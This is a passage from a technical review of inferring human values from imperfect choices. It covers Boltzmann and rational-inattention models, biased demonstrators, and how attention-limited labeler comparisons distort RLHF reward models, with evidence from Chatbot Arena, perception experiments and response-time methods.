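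Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network used to learn it planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

Schwarzer and colleagues have since avoided the inaccurate planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Given 5,000 examples of behaviour paired with rewards, the network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test for every type of biased demonstrator. It also learned from simulated gestures in which a robot arm reached towards a goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal in a pick-and-place task, compared with 90% for one trained on the true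 rewards.

So the disappointing 2019 result was partly an engineering problem. The method still needs training tasks with known rewards, and the people it is applied to must behave like those in its training data. Inattentive people may not meet the second requirement, merely because their expectations differ. As the previous section showed, people with different expectations can make the same choices while valuing the safe option differently. A network trained on only one such group would infer the wrong values for the others.

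### Errors that repeat

Boltzmann choice usually treats each mistake as independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has taken a longer route to work four days in a row. The usual model, given the true reward, still predicts the shorter route on day five. In the paper's model, the person draws a whole policy, or rule for acting, with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward) and then sticks to it, so after four days on the longer route the model predicts the longer route again.

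In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it predicted real players far better than the usual Boltzmann model and about as well as a model trained on much more human data.

Repeated errors should matter for inferring rewards too. Suppose the shorter route is better for this person, who has a 27% chance of choosing the longer one by mistake. Four independent mistakes have a probability of about 0.5%, while one mistake repeated four times has a probability of 27%. A learner that assumes independence will therefore become much too sure that the person likes the longer route. Inattention can easily cause repeated mistakes, because someone who never checks the alternative makes the same choice every day. However, Laidlaw and Dragan gave their model the true reward. They hope it would also improve reward inference, but they didn't test this.

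People may also correct their errors over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what is good. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall eventually disappears, the observer can find the best action but not how much better it is. If the person's choices settle into Boltzmann choice with a known β, the observer can also recover the sizes of the rewards, once their total is fixed. Here too, much of the precision in the learned rewards comes from the assumed error model.

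### Drivers who overlook the ice

The experiment closest to rational inattention is probably the one in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025). Its simulated drivers plan with a simplified picture of the road. Each driver chooses which objects to include, weighing a better plan against the effort of tracking more objects. Drivers can also habitually notice or ignore certain things. For example, a driver who tends to ignore ice may plan a route over it and skid.

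Banerjee and colleagues tried to explain such a driver's behaviour with standard inverse reinforcement learning. They gave the algorithm the true rewards and let it fit the amount of noise, how much the driver discounted the future, and an extra reward for driving on ice. It still couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. But in the safe-or-risky example, the wrong model fitted perfectly. An analyst can therefore sometimes, but not always, detect inattention from a bad fit.

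Banerjee and colleagues could recover many of the drivers' habits when they used the correct attention model. In a simulator built on real traffic scenes, 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough. In the simpler road world, habits involving parked cars were harder to estimate because the large penalty for hitting one mostly overrides the habit.

The experiment doesn't show how much inattention distorts inferred rewards, because the algorithm already had the true rewards. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together, and testing on real people, to future work. Their drivers also choose what to ignore as though they already knew what would happen if they ignored it, whereas a rationally inattentive person has only a prior.

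*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) estimates rewards and information costs together from real behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this kind of joint estimation as a way to test for bounded rationality using choices alone. But nobody knows the YouTube users' true rewards, so a good fit to their behaviour can't confirm that the estimates are right.

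### Why better predictions can mean worse rewards

A learner sees choices but never rewards, so we usually judge its model by how well it predicts choices. In the safe-or-risky example, this test favours a wrong value for the safe option. A Boltzmann learner with β = 2 predicts the choice rates exactly if it values the safe option at 0.963, but predicts far too many risky choices if it uses the true value.

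The problem gets worse when people work towards distant goals. A student might revise for 60 evenings and then sit an exam. A model in which the student revises only because they enjoy it predicts 60 of the 61 days correctly. A model that includes the exam but slightly overestimates how often the student takes an evening off might predict only 55. The first model predicts better, but a machine relying on it would keep arranging revision sessions even if the university cancelled the exam.

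A model of human error may fit behaviour very well and still be almost useless for learning rewards. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people, a Boltzmann model could match their behaviour closely, and the fitted β hardly varied between reward functions. But the learner couldn't recover the true reward function, because all the candidates fitted about equally well.

Testing the model in a changed situation, such as one without the exam or with a different share of good risky options, will often reveal these problems, but testing it on more data from the same situation won't. Even a changed situation may not reveal the error for someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, since a model that treats smoking as a preference could predict that person's behavior correctly in a wide range of situations.

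### A test with known rewards

None of these studies compares how accurately rational inattention and Boltzmann choice recover a known reward, but the experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could choose repeatedly between a safe payment and a gamble whose outcome depends on the number of red balls on a screen. The experimenter would tell them the safe payment and the share of good gambles, and vary both between blocks.

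Each learner would first fit its β or information cost on calibration blocks, using known payments. In the remaining blocks, it would infer the safe payment from the choices. The rival models should include a Boltzmann model with a constant bonus for the gamble, carried over from calibration, and at least one model with an information cost other than Shannon's. The experimenter would then compare the errors in the inferred payments, and how much participants would lose if each learner chose for them in a new block.

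Dean and Neligh's experiment with different priors allows a rough version of this test, because a right answer was always worth $10. Suppose a learner knows this for option A, which was right in state 1, but has to infer what a right answer is worth for option B. Applying the two formulas to the average choice rates gives these estimates:

| Prior chance of state 1 | Assuming Boltzmann choice | Assuming Shannon cost |
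| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $7.40 | $9.30 |
| 60% | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| 75% | $1.80 | $17.10 |
| 85% | −$0.20 | $29.30 |

At the 60% prior, the Boltzmann estimate is a quarter of the true value, while the Shannon estimate is almost exactly right. At the two higher priors, both estimates are poor. The Boltzmann estimate implies at the lower of these that people hardly care about getting B right, and at the higher that they would rather get it wrong. The Shannon estimate has the right sign but is too high, and at 85% it is further from the true value of $10 than the Boltzmann estimate is.

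The correction seems to break down because its formula didn't describe how the subjects chose at the two higher priors. Given their average accuracy at the 50% prior, Shannon cost implies that they should always have picked A at those higher priors, but many kept picking B. The averages also combine 54 people who probably had different information costs, and a proper test would estimate each person's separately.

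## Limited attention in the comparisons that train language models

Labelers who compare a language model's answers have good reasons to skim. The answers can be long, checking a single claim may take minutes, and labelers may gain little by finding an error. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) works out what a reward model learns from labels made with limited attention if its developer assumes the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

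### Close pairs and hidden differences

For a comparison between answers i and j, Xing's model is

log odds of choosing i over j = η(i, j) + β(i, j) × [R(i) − R(j)].

R is the deliberative reward, the evaluation a person would give after processing all the relevant information. The attention multiplier β(i, j) is how strongly the true difference in R affects the label. It is never negative and can vary from pair to pair. The default η(i, j) covers anything else that affects the choice, such as the order of the answers, their format or the labeler's expectations. If every default is zero and every multiplier is the same, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

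Suppose labelers choose A over B 52.5% of the time, which means log odds of 0.1. If the multiplier is 1, A is better by only 0.1, so the two answers are close in quality. If the multiplier is 0.02, A is better by 5, but the difference is hard to notice. For example, B might cite a court case that doesn't exist, and hardly anyone looks it up.

A Bradley–Terry learner treats two answers as nearly tied both when they are about equally good and when the difference between them is hard to spot. The first case does little harm, since either answer would do. In the second, one answer might cite an invented court case that raters often miss, and the reward model then learns that inventing a court case hardly matters. Xing expects this problem to be worst where oversight matters most, because people find the outputs of more capable systems harder to judge.

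### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Xing's main example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and labelers see each pair equally often. The number ε is small and positive.

| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log odds for the better answer | Choose the better answer if ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
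| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

Most labelers are right about every pair. But when log odds are small, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to finding the rewards whose differences come closest to the log odds by least squares. If C's reward is fixed at 0, and A and B get x and y, the fit minimises

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B above A.

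This happens because A wins both of its comparisons narrowly, while B loses one narrowly and wins the other by a wide margin. The Bradley–Terry model can fit the wide margin only by giving B a high reward. More labels of the same kind don't help. The result doesn't depend on ε being tiny either. At ε = 0.4, the exact fit gives A a reward of about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so it predicts that 53% of labelers will choose B over A, when 60% actually choose A.

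The reversal requires attention to vary a lot. With these true rewards and small log odds, B overtakes A only if the multiplier for B and C is more than twice the sum of the other two. Here that multiplier is 5ε and the threshold is 3ε. The reversal also depends on how often labelers see each pair. If they saw A and B together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first.

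### The cycle condition

Log odds add up under the Bradley–Terry model, so ε for A over B and 5ε for B over C imply 6ε for A over C, but the actual figure is ε. Adding the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Xing proves that a single set of rewards can reproduce all the log odds exactly if and only if the total is zero around every loop.

Without defaults, equal multipliers always pass this test, because they only rescale the rewards. Unequal multipliers generally fail it.

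Rewards can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose the multiplier is always 1 and good formatting adds 1.5 to an answer's log odds. A well-formatted answer that is worse by 1 then beats a plain one 62% of the time. Every loop still adds up to zero, because the fitted rewards include the formatting bonus.

### Different rewards, same labels

A more flexible model might seem able to recover the true rewards. Xing shows that it can't do so from the labels alone. Choose any rewards and any multipliers, and set each default to

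η(i, j) = observed log odds − β(i, j) × [R(i) − R(j)].

The model then fits perfectly, even if the chosen rewards put C first. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with the multipliers and defaults corresponding to the planner. A Bayesian prior or a larger neural network may favour one explanation over another, but the labels provide no evidence for that preference.

The result is much weaker without defaults, because the rewards must agree with every majority. In the three-answer example, only the order A, B, C is possible. A learner could find that order by counting majorities, so the reversal comes from the Bradley–Terry fit, not the labels. The learner still can't determine the sizes of the gaps, because any gap in the right direction fits if the multiplier is adjusted to match.

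Developers can rarely count majorities, though. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that each comparison is typically judged only once in large-scale training. The reward model therefore has to combine labels from different pairs, which causes problems.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose a learner knows the multiplier β and knows that one of two answers is better by δ, but not which. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below α, it needs at least

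n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, that is 4 labels at a multiplier of 1, 324 at 0.1 and 32,400 at 0.01. These are minimums. A simple majority vote at a multiplier of 0.1 would need about 1,100.

The number of labels needed grows so quickly because, when the choice is nearly even, the information a label gives about the gap is proportional to β². One label made with ten times the attention is then as informative as a hundred made with the original amount. A Bradley–Terry learner needs just as many labels for a pair that really is close in value, but ranking that pair wrongly does little harm.

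Xing proves a similar limit for learners that must pick one reward function from many. The limit holds even if the learner uses earlier labels to decide which pair to show next, so choosing better questions can't make up for labelers' inattention. Helping labelers check an answer could make up for it, and Xing suggests judging methods of assisting human evaluators by how much they raise the multiplier on the comparisons that matter.

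### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for loops that don't add up in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data set has 57,477 votes on 64 models, and 31% of the votes are ties. Xing dropped the ties and kept only the pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

The log odds for these pairs are the sum of a part that some set of scores reproduces and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets in which the Bradley–Terry model was true. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these data sets and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

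The result held when Xing required 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. No single loop stood out, so the evidence comes from the overall excess.

The best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that Xing's theory predicts from the size of the cyclic part. Much of that loss is sampling noise. Xing roughly estimates the loss without it at 0.0013 bits, which for two evenly matched models corresponds to misjudging the win rate by about two percentage points.

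So a single score per model describes these votes well, though not perfectly. But a good fit doesn't show that the scores measure deliberative reward, because a bonus for length or formatting wouldn't create cycles.

### Judging the angles of bars

Xing's other data come from an experiment by Gabriela Tavares, Pietro Perona and Antonio Rangel, in which the correct answers were known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters varied how much closer one bar was than the other across seven levels, from 3 in favour of one bar to 3 in favour of the other. They also recorded how long people took and where they looked.

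The log odds of a choice rose by an average of 1.14 per step of the gap, ranging from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. This sixfold difference in the multiplier may reflect eyesight as much as attention.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about that difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

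People were also more likely to choose a bar the longer they looked at it. For a given gap, an extra second of looking went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing that bar, nearly as much as widening the gap by one step. This looks like a default in Xing's model, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Xing concludes that response time is enough for a developer to tell near-ties from large differences that labelers haven't worked out. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. People responded faster when a visible difference was larger, but the experiment included no large differences that were hard to see, so it can't show how long people take to judge those.

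### What rational inattention adds

Xing describes the model as motivated by rational inattention, not derived from it. If the labeler sometimes picks each answer, Matějka and McKay's formula matches Xing's model for a given true state, with 1/λ as the multiplier and the default weights supplying the default. Averaging over many possible states doesn't generally give the same formula.

The standard theory also doesn't explain why multipliers would differ. If λ is the same for every comparison, the multiplier 1/λ is too, and only the defaults change. Xing therefore lets the information cost vary between comparisons. This is plausible, because Dean and Neligh's subjects found it much harder to tell similar numbers of balls apart. But it is an extra assumption, and the three-answer reversal depends on it.

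With a constant λ, a hidden flaw could instead produce a large majority for the wrong answer. If labelers expect polished answers to be correct, they might choose the polished answer every time without checking it, like the employer who rejects every applicant unread. Xing's advice to be especially suspicious of near-even splits on questions of safety is sensible, but developers who follow it would still miss this kind of error.

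### Cycles without inattention

Cycles can also arise when everyone pays full attention. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that under a standard model of individual rankings, majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, even with three labelers.

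People who agree on the ranking can also break the Bradley–Terry pattern if some are more consistent than others. A group with equal numbers of people like the least and most sensitive participants in the bar experiment would be right 77% of the time when the gap is one step. From that figure, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 92% for two steps, but the group would be right only 85% of the time.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, mentions another cause: different attributes can dominate different comparisons, such as accuracy in one pair and tone in the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies choices made by language models themselves and proposes that a mixture of several consistent rankings explains the apparent cycles in those choices.

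The reversal can also happen without limited attention. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which one answer would beat every other in a majority vote, but standard training gives the highest reward to a different answer.

Chatbot Arena pools many users and prompts, so any of these causes could be at work there. Xing acknowledges that limited attention is only one possible explanation for the cycles. A better test would hold the people and the answers fixed and change only how easy the answers are to check. If the cycles shrank when checking became easier, limited attention would be the likely cause.

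### What response times can separate

Most recent work on response times in preference learning uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, noisy evidence about two options builds up until it reaches a boundary at b or −b, and the person chooses. The average rate of buildup is the drift v, which researchers take to be the reward difference. The log odds of choosing the better option are 2bv, so the choices alone look like Bradley–Terry data. The average response time is (b/v) tanh(bv).

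Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that the model can describe someone who learns about both options and stops when further waiting isn't worth its constant cost. That makes it a close relative of rational inattention. Whether it can separate close pairs from hidden differences depends on how inattention enters:

| Situation | Drift | Boundary | Chooses the better answer | Average time (model units) |
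| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful labeler, close answers | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Careful labeler, large difference that is hard to find | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Hasty labeler, large difference that is easy to find | 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.06 |

Response times can reveal haste, because a hasty labeler stops at a low boundary. But if a flaw is hard to find, evidence about it builds up slowly, as it does when the answers are nearly equal, so the first two rows have the same choices and response times. A labeler who never suspects a flaw might answer quickly and confidently.

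Response times could help more with the problem of averaging over people with different tastes. Suppose 70% of labelers mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2. With a boundary of 1, the group chooses A 52% of the time, although the average reward difference favours B. The stronger preference of the minority can't be seen in the choices alone, but it can be seen in the response times, because the labelers who prefer B answer about twice as fast.

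Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting each choice by a certain function of its response time recovers the average reward difference, no matter how much tastes vary. Each anonymous labeler needs to give only one answer. The method estimates the boundary from the same data, relying mostly on the fastest responses. It assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but real labelers probably differ in how cautious they are.

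The test used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The goal was to recover the group's average preferences from a pooled sample. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in direction, the method scored about 0.998 and Bradley–Terry about 0.994. The gain is small, and the target was itself an average of Bradley–Terry estimates for each person.

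Other methods use the same link between time and preference. In the diffusion model, the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average time equals v/b, which is proportional to the reward difference. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases its estimator on this ratio. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a model can't always adapt to a new person's rewards from choices alone, but can if it is also given response times that follow the diffusion model.

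The results from real language model data are less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues assume only that a given labeler tends to answer faster when a preference is stronger. Their method ranks each labeler's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. In simulations, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% as much data. But on MultiPref, a data set labeled by 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help identify strong preferences. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding.

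Measuring strength by agreement among the four people who labeled each comparison did raise the reward model's score on a separate benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement doesn't solve Xing's problem, because four people who all miss the same flaw will disagree as often as four people who see two equally good answers.

### Varying β by comparison

A developer could instead estimate how reliable each label is and adjust β to match. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each chatbot user is and filters out careless feedback. It treats attentiveness as constant for each user, but suggests letting it vary with the prompt and responses, since people may skim long responses and read more closely when there is a clear right answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models the labeler's rationality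 as a function of context and learns it together with the rewards. Xing's result implies that this can work only if the function is restricted in some way, because the labels alone determine only the product of the rationality and the reward gap.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in outside information by asking a language model to judge each label. If the judge gives a probability D that the labeler's choice reflects a cognitive bias, the label gets

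β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a label and k sets how sharply the discount begins. The method largely ignores labels that the judge finds suspicious.

They tested it on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before this training. A model trained with β set by the judge did so 67.6% of the time.

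The improvement depended almost entirely on how often the judge detected the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds it detected less than 55% of the time. So the method works when a machine can already recognise the mistake, and that is least certain for hidden differences.

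Horter and colleagues' β also differs from Xing's attention multiplier, which is the same whichever answer in a pair the labeler picks. β depends on the pick, so choosing the biased answer counts for less than choosing the other one. In effect, the judge steers the learner toward one answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism.

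### Labels without a settled preference

Xing's model assumes that a deliberative reward exists and that attention limits how much of it the labels reflect. But some labels may not reflect any settled preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had originally called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people chose between two AI answers and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the choice. Some people didn't notice and justified the answer they had rejected.

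Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistencies in two existing data sets, both with ratings out of 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of pairs differed by that much, although the paired prompts were less alike. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

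Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They judged that the content gave no basis for a stable preference in 57% of these cases, as with the greeting. In another 32%, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and weighed the considerations differently each time.

They doubt that inattention explains all of this, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. That is a good argument against general carelessness, but not against rational inattention. Someone who allocates attention sensibly would read an attention check closely, because failing it has consequences, and barely glance at a reply to "Hello". Their ratings would also depend on wording if it affected how easy a prompt was to judge. Giving people more time or a larger reward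 for care would help to separate the explanations. Their answers should become more consistent if the cause was inattention, but not if they had no preference to begin with.

Labels can also shift when people's expectations change. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. Those who saw the crash leaned more towards caution (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. A default in Xing's model could describe this shift, but the shift needn't be a mistake, because cautious driving is better for a car that can't handle faster driving.

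Inconsistent labels can skew aggregate judgments. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts as less harmful by an average of 13 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining labels would be better.

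## Whether an inattentive choice shows what a person values

Even if rational inattention predicted people's choices perfectly, a machine couldn't read their values straight off the theory. It would also have to assume that people are trying to get what they value, and that what they would choose with free information is what they really want. The case for doing so is a short argument:

1. A person has stable values. In any given state, each option has a fixed reward for them.
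2. Their mistakes come from facts they haven't learned. If they knew the state, they would choose the best option.
3. They allocate attention as well as possible, given its cost.
4. So a learner that works out what they would choose if attention cost nothing has found out what they value.

If values are stable and mistakes come only from missing facts, a fully informed choice shows which option the person values more. A learner that assumes optimal attention can also infer this from uninformed choices, and can estimate how much more the person values that option.

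### Values made up on the spot

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have a ready-made ranking of their options. In their account, people judge options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and only then decide. Sometimes they can't weigh them, for example when choosing between staying in a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent, since adding a small sum of money to one wouldn't make them prefer it. A reward function, however, has to assign one option a higher value or give both the same value.

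Other evidence suggests irrelevant details can shift people's valuations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Rational inattention can't easily explain this, because someone who knows the digits are irrelevant has the same prior and the same rewards whatever the digits are, so they should offer the same price.

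There is evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. The effort of paying attention could partly explain this, because an earlier question may bring a relevant consideration to mind without effort.

A weaker version of the argument assumes only that people would reach the same evaluation once they had considered everything relevant, even if their values weren't settled in advance. Deliberative reward relies on this assumption, but it isn't guaranteed to hold either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambling problems in which many people's choices conflict with expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. So reflection can change people's evaluations, but it may not lead everyone to the same one,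 or lead one person to the same one every time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. That seems right when comparing decisions about the same problem, but people also think longest about the choices they find hardest. A better check would be to give someone the same facts in different orders, with enough time and incentive to consider them, and see whether their answers agree. The answers probably would agree for a choice between two routes to work, but this is much less clear for a choice between two countries or for the inconsistent chatbot ratings described earlier.

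In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) discusses a general problem in economics, which is how to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices when we don't fully understand why they are inconsistent. Rational inattention is one possible reason, but a learner that applies it to every inconsistency will sometimes "correct" a choice when the person had no settled value.

### Mistakes that survive full information

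Present bias doesn't depend on missing facts. In the version that Evans and colleagues use, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, a person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because the $110 counts as only $55. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, they take the $100 after all, even though they knew everything relevant from the start.

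Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, not foreseeing that a donut shop on the way will tempt her, and ends up going into the shop. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Alice's walk is odd whether she prefers donuts or the café, because another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. If she was tempted, she probably prefers the café. But if she didn't know that the nearer branch was open, she may simply have wanted a donut. A learner that assumes every mistake comes from missing facts has to favour the second explanation, so it may get her preference backwards. Telling her about the nearer branch would help to show which explanation is right. If she just didn't know about it, she would go there next time, but if she was tempted,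 she might walk past the second branch again.

People who watched these walks also found them ambiguous. When Evans and colleagues made it clear that the walker knew the facts, and showed earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without that background, people more often mentioned false beliefs or different preferences, suggesting, for example, that Beth was heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

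Present bias can be included in the model, as Evans and colleagues do when they infer a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. But each extra kind of mistake the model allows lets more sets of values fit the same choices. In the earlier donut example, the model only narrowly favoured the café, and of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred it. Both results are a weak basis for choosing where someone should eat.

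### Facts that never come to mind

Even when a person chooses badly only because they lack a fact, the effort of learning it may not be why they lack it. *Frictions or Mental Gaps* (Handel and Schwartzstein, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of reasons why consumers don't use available information. Frictions include search costs, switching costs and rational inattention. Mental gaps arise when people hold wrong beliefs or don't have something relevant in mind. Handel and Schwartzstein find that most of the highly cited papers in the area assume one mechanism or lump several together.

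Suppose two people each buy a flat on a flood plain without reading the 40-page survey. One considered the risk of flooding and decided the survey was too long to be worth reading. The other never thought about floods. The first buyer's choice is some evidence that they thought the risk was small or wouldn't mind a flood very much, but the second buyer's choice gives no evidence of how much they would mind one. A learner that assumes rational inattention would interpret both choices the same way.

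A one-page summary, available on request, might change the first buyer's decision but not the second's. Handel and Schwartzstein argue that the distinction matters most for policies like this one, which try to remove a particular obstacle. It matters less for policies that steer people directly towards better options, provided someone can find out what people value without knowing why they chose badly. A value learner that relies on rational inattention can't ignore the distinction, because it uses the reason for a mistake to infer what the person values.

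A person's wrong beliefs interfere less with value learning than facts that never come to mind. A learner that knows about a wrong belief can correct for it, as in the safe-or-risky example, but it has no such simple correction for a possibility the person never considered.

### Deciding how to decide

An older objection to the assumption of optimal attention is that someone who finds it too hard to choose the best action may also find it too hard to choose the best way of choosing one. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines a choice between $100 for certain and a payment of $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The person understands the rule but doesn't know which amount they would get. They could try to calculate the answer, so calculating is a further option. But they may not know whether their calculator can manage it, so finding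 that out is another option, and so on without end.

Lipman shows that a modeller can nevertheless complete the list. The modeller starts with the available actions, adds every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about them, then adds every way of reducing the uncertainty about those, and so on. Infinitely many rounds may not be enough, because a new procedure could draw on all of those rounds and so not belong to any of them. But if the modeller continues far enough beyond that, the list stops growing. It then contains every way of deciding, including every way of deciding how to decide, together with the person's impression of each one. The person just picks whatever looks best, without going through any of these rounds.

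We can consistently assume that someone with limited abilities makes the best of them. But the option that looks best to them may be far from the best, and Lipman doesn't explain how people's impressions arise from the facts. He suspects that even the layout of a problem affects these impressions. Someone with a list of 45,000 strategies would probably notice that the first is worse than the second, but might not if the better one were in row 20,000.

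A person's wrong impression of their information cost needn't stop a learner from finding out what the person values. Suppose the person in the safe-or-risky example has an information cost of 0.5 but thinks it is 1, and so looks less closely. Their choices follow Matějka and McKay's formula with λ = 1. A learner that knows what the risky option pays can estimate this λ from the choices, apply the usual correction, and still find that the safe option is worth 0.5. The learner would need the true cost only to work out how well off the choice leaves the person.

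The correction fails when the person's behavior doesn't fit any stable cost. Howard finds that weaker chess players spent too much time mainly when their clocks ran low, and in one of the studies he cites, how much people would pay for information was barely related to its value to them. Bronchetti and colleagues find signs that people may be uncertain or consistently wrong about their own attention costs, and that experience doesn't necessarily correct this.

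### What choices alone can't show

Even if all three premises survive these objections, the learner can't establish them by watching people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the rewards and always produces that behaviour. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does based on what it infers, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes the machine's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

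The usual remedy for this is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A program that contains any sensible account of someone's values and biases can work out the person's behaviour, and a few more commands turn that behaviour into an absurd account, such as "values doing exactly this". The simplest absurd account therefore never needs a much longer program than the sensible one. It probably needs a shorter one, because the sensible account has to include extra detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

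The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character, but doing so would only hide the assumption in the language.

Simplicity is even less help in ruling out an account with every value reversed, since that account needs only two extra minus signs. In rational inattention, a person maximises expected reward minus the cost of information. Someone with exactly the opposite values who minimised their own expected reward plus the cost of information would make the same choices.

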